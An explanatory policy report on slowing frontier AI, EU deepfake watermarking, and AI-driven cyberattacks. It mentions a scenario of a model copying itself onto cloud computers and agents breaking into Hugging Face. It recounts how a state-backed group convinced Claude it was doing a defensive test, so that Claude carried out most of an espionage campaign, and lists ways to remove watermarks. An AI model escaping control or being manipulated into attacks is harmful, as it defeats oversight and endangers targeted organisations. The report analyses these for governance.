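Governments can still make some preparations. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers before its developer has released it. A government can decide today who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal power that agency would use to order the cloud company to shut the computers down. The researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which costs little.

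The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may not be enough. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time.

The measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for gradual loss of control have a different limit. An agency can remove an AI system from a company's board only while people still have the power to do so and can tell that its decisions are bad. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some harm could become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly. Remedy cannot help with such harm, which leaves avoidance, defence and control over which systems developers build and release.

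## The case for limiting how fast AI develops

Institutions need years to prepare for AI, and lawmakers are not much faster. The EU began enforcing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models two years after adopting the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

Safeguards are late too. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Supporters of a slowdown conclude that developers should hold back until the rules and safeguards are ready.

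### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI. They said the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

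They turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two companies might both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each does better by speeding up whatever its rival does, so both race. A law that binds both can let them slow down together. A private agreement might do so too, but competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

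### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though this is a personal forecast rather than a test result. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

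In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He does not insist on this order.

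In November he turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements:

- risk assessments, which developers would repeat whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally;
- testing and auditing by outsiders;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

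Under his plan, the government could block training runs it considers too risky. The speed limit would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Simple arithmetic shows what the wait is for. Suppose a company needs six months to build a new generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. An endless series of generations would then fit into a single year:

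6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

No real company could keep this up, because training takes time and chips. But a compulsory 90-day wait would limit a chain in which each model helps to build its successor to about four new models a year, however good the models became at research. A 60-day wait would allow about six. The wait would make little difference while generations are many months apart, but would matter more as development sped up. Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, so the wait wouldn't be a pause.

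Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which would allow a chain of about 26 models a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also put off the first training phase of its next models from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but they are voluntary, and it can drop them if its rivals pull ahead.

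### Capability limits and bans

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Amodei's wait ends on a fixed date even if nobody has solved the safety problem, whereas under the OpenAI proposal a company might reach a limit within a month and then have to stay there for years.

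Neither proposal is a ban. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority for the next Congress.

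A ban also has support outside Congress. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute supporting a moratorium on superintelligence, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Some commentators who support pacing doubt that it is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful engineering can make the risks very small but doesn't really argue for it.

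A capability limit can turn into a ban if nobody finds adequate safeguards, because nobody would be allowed to pass it. Altman and Brockman accept this, since they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

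| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What could the government block? | Dangerous models | Any advanced model that lacks approval | Models it considers unacceptably dangerous, with emergency orders available almost at once |
| What could it require? | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, human oversight of AI research |
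| Who would inspect the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since its first version. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the July bill, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

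Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think a licence of this kind would largely put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own, as Fortune reported. The government can therefore already slow releases, but it is much less clear that it can control how a company uses a model it never releases, such as to build the next one.

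Only the SAFE AI Act deals with that directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities or how much the developer puts into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presents the bill as a way to stop relying on companies' promises (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

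The draft law's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time the models that worried its sponsors will probably be obsolete. It also has just one Republican backer, Maloy.

### A limit needs a measure and a way to check it

Slowing AI development is meant to give researchers time to develop better techniques, but it requires some of those techniques from the start. For example, a rule might require companies to wait before using a "much stronger" model to help build the next one. Enforcing that rule requires a way to measure how much stronger the model is. Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

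Tests give only a lower bound of a model's capabilities, so a model that seems to be below a limit may already be above it, or a better scaffold may push it over later. OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, also has flaws. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips and computing time. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so regulators would have to lower such a limit repeatedly to hold capabilities steady.

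Compliance with a limit on pace also has to be checked. An outside auditor who tests a finished model can't see whether the company's researchers were using it during the waiting period. An evaluator with an office in the building and access to internal records is much more likely to find out. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

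There also need to be enough evaluators, and they need to work quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to test models before release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staff and tools. Without a deadline, an overworked agency would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. Still, the institute thinks government testing could be faster than building an industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

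### Who benefits from a slower race?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example by backing rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of the call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. If the whole field slows equally, the leader keeps its lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay.

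The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that *Politico* published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today.

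But these facts are a stronger argument against letting companies write the law than against slowing down. In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many other groups asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Most of these groups have no AI models to sell. Amodei's November essay is also more demanding than the October draft. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would want the opposite on both points.

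### China and lost benefits

A slowdown in the United States might let China take the lead. If American companies are six months ahead and lose three months of that lead with each new generation of models, it will be gone after two generations. This calculation overstates the effect of Amodei's wait, because work with older models would continue, but it shows that the United States could not slow down for long without losing its lead if China kept going.

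Amodei replies that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow China down by other means. He supports tighter export controls on chips and, according to Mowshowitz, three bills meant to restrain China. He also wants talks with Beijing, and the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. His reply is reasonable for a delay of weeks or months, but a delay of several years would need an agreement with China, and the chip-based methods for verifying compliance are not ready.

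Slowing AI could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a one-year slowdown would lead to the deaths of many patients who would otherwise have lived. Supporters of a slowdown answer that a catastrophe could destroy the benefits altogether. If that loss equalled 100 years of benefits, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to settle the matter, and the delay achieves nothing unless companies spend the time on safety. Limiting only the development of stronger models would do less harm, since hospitals and laboratories could keep using the existing ones.

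### Does the AI Act make a slowdown unnecessary?

The European Commission answered Amodei's September essay by pointing to its existing powers, which may be enough to deal with a single dangerous product on the European market.

Those powers apply to one model at a time, but supporters of pacing worry about how fast new models arrive. A developer could assess each model properly and still move on to the next before anyone understood the last one. The Act also sets no minimum interval between generations and no cap on their capabilities. The Office could perhaps require a delay to reduce systemic risk, but it would have to justify the delay for each model, and its powers may not cover models still in testing.

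## Can deepfake rules rest on labels and detection?

The AI Act's rules on deepfakes, in Article 50, require companies to mark what their AI systems generate, but people can remove every kind of mark invented so far. Supporters think an imperfect mark is still worth requiring. Critics answer that anyone who wants to do harm will remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one, so the requirement will mostly affect people who mean no harm.

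### Who has to mark and who has to label

Article 50 requires *providers*, the companies that offer a generative AI system, to mark its audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. It requires *deployers*, the organisations that use such a system, to tell people when a picture or recording is a deepfake. If an advertising agency generates a fake video of a footballer praising a drink, the video generator's provider must embed the hidden mark, and the agency must put a visible label on the advertisement.

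Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a discreet notice is enough. These labelling duties do not cover private individuals who post deepfakes.

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's web page on the Article 50 code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Ball (2026) notes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the later date covers most of the chatbots and image generators people were using over the summer.

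Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) accept in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that in most cases no single marking technique meets the law's requirements of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Companies that sign the code must therefore put at least two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on pictures, audio, video and documents. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no mark.

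Signatories must also offer a free detector, which the public must normally be able to use if they may see the content. For plain text, however, a company may restrict its watermark detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results may be misleading. The code leaves *forensic detection*, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, optional because the drafters thought it too immature to meet the legal standard.

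### How provenance metadata works

When an image generator finishes a picture, the company's software can attach a note saying that AI made it. The software then computes a short code from the picture and the note, and signs that code with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture or the note. Most large companies use an open standard called C2PA for this. Camera makers use it too, so a news photographer can prove that a picture came from a real camera.

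The signature makes the note hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the picture. A screenshot copies the picture without the note, and many programs drop the note when they save a file in another format. A picture without a note may be a genuine photograph, a fake that has lost its note or the product of a tool that never added one.

An image watermark is meant to survive when the note is lost, because software hides it in tiny changes to the pixels. But reading the watermark requires a matching detector, whereas any C2PA program can read the note.

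### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The meeting was long and", the next word might be "dull" or "tiring", and the choice would hardly matter to the reader.

A watermark hides a pattern in many such choices. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method, the "green list", which Adobe's *The AI watermark paradox* describes. It works in four steps:

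1. The software combines a secret key with the text just before the next token, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them a little more often. Where only one word makes sense, the tilt changes nothing.
3. It makes a new split for the following token, so "dull" may be green in one sentence and red in the next.
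4. Later, a detector with the same key reconstructs each split and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt.

Suppose each split is half green and half red, and the detector examines 200 tokens. A person who knows nothing of the key will hit the green list about half the time, so the detector expects 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The *z-score* tells how many standard deviations the actual count lies above 100. If 130 tokens are green:

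z = (130 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one text in 50,000. With 115 green tokens, z is only about 2.1, and roughly one human-written text in 50 would score at least that high.

Editing can turn the first result into the second. If someone rewrites half of the 130-green text in their own words, the remaining 100 tokens include about 65 green ones and the new words add about 50, for a total of 115. A longer text with the same share of green tokens, 57.5%, has a higher z-score, about 4.7 for 1,000 tokens.

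Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold. Suppose a group of universities sets it at a z-score of about 2.3, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If they check a million human-written essays, they will wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. If they also check 10,000 watermarked essays and the detector catches 90% of those, it will raise 19,000 alarms in total, more than half of them false. A threshold of 4.2 would cut the false alarms to about a dozen, but students who rewrote half of their essays would escape detection.

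### How Claude's watermark differs

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, uses a related watermarking method that doesn't favour particular words. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of the random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the underlying idea in 2022 while working at OpenAI.

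In Aaronson's original scheme, the key and the preceding words produce a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. If *p* is the probability the model gave that word, the software picks the word with the highest value of *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>. Say "dull" has a probability of 0.6 and happens to get 0.5, while "tiring" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.8:

- dull: 0.5<sup>1/0.6</sup> ≈ 0.31
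- tiring: 0.8<sup>1/0.4</sup> ≈ 0.57

"Tiring" is chosen this time, but over many draws "dull" is still chosen 60% of the time, as it would be without a watermark. The detector recalculates *r* for every word in the text. These values average about 0.5 in human writing and are unusually high in watermarked writing. Google's version replaces this formula with a small knockout tournament between candidate words.

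Some of the public argument about Claude confused the two methods. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) describes a nudge towards one of two groups of words, which is the green-list method. That method can make writing slightly worse because it changes how likely each word is to be chosen. The objection that watermarking worsens writing is much weaker against Claude's method. Google tested SynthID-Text on part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

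Claude's watermark also gets weaker in short or edited text, though the figures from the green-list example do not apply to it. The watermark is sparse in factual passages and computer code, where the model has few free choices. It shows only that Claude processed a text. If a novelist asks Claude to translate her own chapter, the translation will be marked even though the ideas are all hers.

Removing the mark on purpose is fairly easy. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson lists several ways, such as translating the text into French and back, or asking the model to put an emoji between words and then deleting the emojis. He adds that a theoretical result suggests no text watermark can be foolproof. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, a developer released a tool that he said removed Claude's mark.

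### What the audits found

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the law applied and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. This supports the case for a legal duty to mark images, since the techniques existed but most companies had not adopted them.

Text watermarking has the same history. Aaronson had a working watermark at OpenAI in 2022, but the company's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared that customers would move to a competitor that didn't watermark. A law that binds all competitors removes that fear, and Anthropic says it introduced its watermark to comply with the AI Act. So a rule can get companies to use a technique they had avoided for competitive reasons, even if the technique is imperfect.

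The new duties have been less successful at giving people working detectors. After 2 August, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. Some of the gaps in Europe may be excusable because the EU deadline for older systems had not yet passed, but a similar Californian law already applied to providers with at least a million users.

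Labelling and detection lag further behind for text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's marking concentrated on images and audio. Anthropic has a free tool that reads the metadata on Claude's files, but its watermark detector is in private preview for approved organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On 2 December, the day the transition ended, EUobserver's *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) found that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Aaronson told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

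Even good detectors would be hard to use if every company had its own. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that all run the same open model and each mark its output with their own key. Anyone checking a suspicious post would have to try 100 detectors. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, a human-written text would also trigger one false alarm on average. Bontcheva and colleagues describe a possible remedy, a "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use, but companies would have to agree on a common signpost.

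Most people will never open a detector. They depend on social media platforms to read the mark and show a label, which Article 50 doesn't require platforms to do. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with its metadata intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, in a description they had to open. In an Indicator audit the same month, five platforms correctly labelled about 30% of 516 AI-made posts. These results predate the new duties, but the platforms were what failed, and the EU code only encourages them to preserve the metadata. China already extends labelling duties to platforms, and from 2027 California will forbid large platforms to strip such marks.

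### Detecting fakes that carry no mark

Forensic detectors are the only option when a fake has no mark. They are trained to recognise statistical traces that AI leaves, such as odd textures or a mouth that moves slightly out of sync with the voice.

Detectors have often done very well on laboratory collections, but they do much worse on fakes from the internet. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that people had seen or heard on social media or sent to a checking service during 2024. The set included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

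These figures are two years old, and both generators and detectors have improved since. But according to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), detectors still perform poorly on fakes from unfamiliar generators, and this is the central open problem in the field. Platforms also compress and resize uploads, which can remove the traces a detector relies on.

*The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Paul Friedl, argues that the EU code was wrong to make forensic detection optional. Friedl accepts that forensic detection is unreliable, but says it may be the only method that works against determined offenders, who will use tools that don't mark their output. He also points out that offenders can test their fakes against a public detector until one passes, so he would give verified users first access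 to the best detectors for pictures, audio and video. That might help fact-checkers, but it would worsen the shortage of public detectors.

More broadly, Friedl objects that Article 50 treats all synthetic media as one problem. The technical evidence supports him, since Gazis and colleagues blame many detection failures on the assumption that one classifier can deal with every kind of deepfake. For example, a bank on a video call can check whether the picture comes from a real camera. Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate* describes a 2024 case in which such a check exposed a fraudster by making his false face visibly glitch. A newspaper that receives an anonymous clip can't run this check and has to rely on other evidence.

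### Does the cost fall on honest users?

Mike Masnick, an American technology writer, thinks the EU's watermarking duty punishes the wrong people. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that the wave of deceptive deepfakes lawmakers feared never arrived. Meanwhile, many people have come to dislike any use of AI, and a watermark gives them a way to accuse others. Because the mark shows only whether AI was used, not how, a writer who asks Claude to check her spelling may be treated like someone who let it write the whole article.

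Stan's example strengthens the objection. The AI Act exempts standard editing, such as grammar correction, from the marking duty, but Anthropic's watermark applies to everything the model writes. Yet a news site can publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if a named person takes responsibility for it.

Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, says in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026) that the conclusions people draw from a mark are a problem of social norms rather than a fault in Anthropic's method. Article 50 is meant to alert readers that AI may have been involved, not to establish who wrote a text. She also thinks an imperfect watermark can satisfy the law, because the duty applies only as far as is "technically feasible". She expects the marks to survive in ordinary use because most people won't bother with removal tools.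 Aaronson and Mowshowitz also expect watermarking to do more good than harm, although people can defeat it.

Edwards shares some of Masnick's worry, though. She fears platforms and courts will start to treat a watermark, or the lack of one, as a sign that something is deceptive or unlawful. She wants evidence of where a text came from kept separate from judgements about whether it is legitimate.

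Masnick is least convincing on the scale of the harm. He may be right that few political deepfakes have fooled the public, but fraudsters have used deepfakes to steal large sums. Romero-Moreno describes a cloned voice that helped thieves take $18.5 million in cryptocurrency in Hong Kong in 2025. Sexual deepfakes are common and do harm even when nobody is deceived. But these examples show that Article 50 does little about the worst cases. The thieves had no reason to use a tool that marks its output, and an employee who hears his manager's voice on the phone is unlikely to run a detector.

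A legal duty can rely on imperfect marks if little depends on any single result. When a platform misses a mark, one more picture goes unlabelled. But expelling a student because of a mark can ruin her career, even though the mark may be a false alarm or she may have used the model only to correct her grammar. Article 50 only requires companies to apply the marks, which is a reasonable use of the technique. Legislators could reduce the risk to honest users by forbidding schools, employers and courts to treat a detection as sufficient proof.

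### Rules that go straight to the harm

Other laws on deepfakes do not require anyone to know whether AI made a picture. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real photographs or realistic computer-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to comply.

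A duty to remove the image within 48 hours helps a schoolgirl who finds a fake nude of herself online much more than a watermark does. She doesn't have to identify who made it or prove which tool they used. But a whole school can see the picture in that time, and the duty does not cover copies in private messages.

Removal also relies on technical tools, although simpler ones. A platform can find exact copies by comparing short codes computed from each file, but cropping a picture changes its code. *Fingerprinting*, which compares what pictures look like, can find altered copies as well. Platforms have used such tools against child abuse images for years.

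The Act's critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fear false complaints. A politician might demand the removal of a lawful but embarrassing picture, and a platform with 48 hours to decide may find it safer to delete it than to investigate. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal right to object before removal. These mistakes resemble a detector's false alarms, but they also result in the removal of lawful pictures.

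The EU's ban on nudification apps, and on image generators without adequate safeguards against such pictures, applies before anyone makes an image. Regulators can enforce this technology-specific rule by testing the system, without tracing individual pictures. The ban cannot stop someone who runs a modified open model on a home computer, but the removal duty still helps the victim, which is a good reason to have both.

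### The Grok scandal

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly under the original photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group could not see the users' requests, so the total may include images of invented people or of people who had consented, but even a small fraction of it would mean many victims.

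| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits image-making through public replies to Grok to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothing; California's attorney general announces an investigation |
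| 26 January | The Commission opens proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act |
| 19 May | The American 48-hour removal duty takes effect |
| 2 December | The EU ban on nudification systems takes effect |

Labels would have achieved almost nothing here. Grok posted many of the pictures under its own name, so viewers knew that AI had made them, but the women were still humiliated. A watermark would not have helped much in tracing who requested the pictures either, because the requests were public and X knew which accounts they came from.

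Regulators opened cases fairly quickly, using general laws on online platforms that were already in force. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, since neither Article 50 nor the nudification ban applied yet. In the United States, publishing an intimate deepfake was already a crime, but platforms had no federal duty to remove one until May. Many of the Grok pictures would probably have fallen outside that law anyway, because it covers nudity and sexual acts rather than bikinis.

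The biggest change to what users could do on X came from the company's own restrictions, nearly three weeks after the trend began. Political pressure and the blocks in Asia probably led the company to act sooner. The first restriction, a paywall, did not make the images less harmful.

The second was a real safeguard, but it had gaps. In January, nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts shortly after X announced the new limits, and in 29 of 43 attempts later in the month. The test was small and used the chatbot rather than Grok's public account on X, where such images had become less frequent. But rival models from Google, OpenAI and Meta all refused the same or very similar requests from the reporters.

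That comparison can help a regulator decide whether a company's safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" under the EU ban. xAI could hardly argue that no good enough filter existed when three competitors already had better filters than its own. The ban therefore also depends on a technical measure and on someone to test it, but testing a filter is simpler than finding unmarked fakes across the internet.

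### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is the share of harmful deepfakes that still carry a readable mark when a victim, bank or fact-checker finds them. Helplines and police forces could collect it by running each reported file through the major providers' detectors. If half the files had a mark, Article 50 would really help investigators and platforms. If only one in a hundred did, Friedl would be right that offenders avoid the marks, and governments should put more of their effort into removal, bans and better forensic tools.

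Masnick's objection needs different evidence. Independent researchers would have to measure how often text detectors flag both human writing and writing that a model has only corrected or translated, and find out what teachers and employers do with the results. If people who had used AI only for spelling were often punished, that would be a strong argument for restricting what others may do with a mark, or for excluding plain text from the duty.

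Some of the other tests are easy to repeat. Now that both of the EU's deadlines have passed, repeating Indicator's audit could show whether the missing detectors are available, and another round of uploads could show whether platforms read the marks. Reporters or regulators could try Reuters' requests on every popular image generator. Testing the removal duty would require platforms to publish how long each removal took, how often the same picture came back and how many lawful pictures they deleted by mistake.

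## Can defenders keep up when AI finds and exploits software flaws?

Programmers can repair a software flaw before an intruder uses it, whereas platforms can remove a deepfake only after somebody has made it. Governments therefore have a choice with cyberattacks that they don't have with deepfakes. They can regulate the AI models that find flaws, rely on developers to reserve the strongest models for trusted defenders, or focus on getting software repaired faster. They can do all three, but people disagree about which matters most, because restricting models can deprive defenders of a tool they need for repairs.

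### From an espionage campaign to AI bug hunters

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation by a group backed by the Chinese state (summarised in Paul Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*). The group convinced Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on a defensive test. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, reports that the group breached a small number of them.

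Most of the targets seem to have withstood the attacks, but the division of labour between people and AI is worrying. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many attacks, provided nothing else limits them.

AI models then became much better at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, used to get mostly worthless bug reports from people using AI, but now get many good ones. The same skills let models break into real companies during tests in 2026, with no attacker directing them.

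### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. As Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026), selected companies and open-source projects get access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. OpenAI has a similar scheme for vetted users called Trusted Access for Cyber. Through its Patch the Planet programme, security firms audit open-source projects. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its own vetting programme and created three levels of access.

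Vetting users can help when filters can't distinguish intruders from security engineers because both ask the same questions. Suppose vetting blocks 95% of intruders and 10% of defenders. If each blocked intruder and defender counts equally, Anderljung and Hazell's formula gives a targetedness ratio of 9.5, compared with 1 for a filter that blocks both groups at the same rate.

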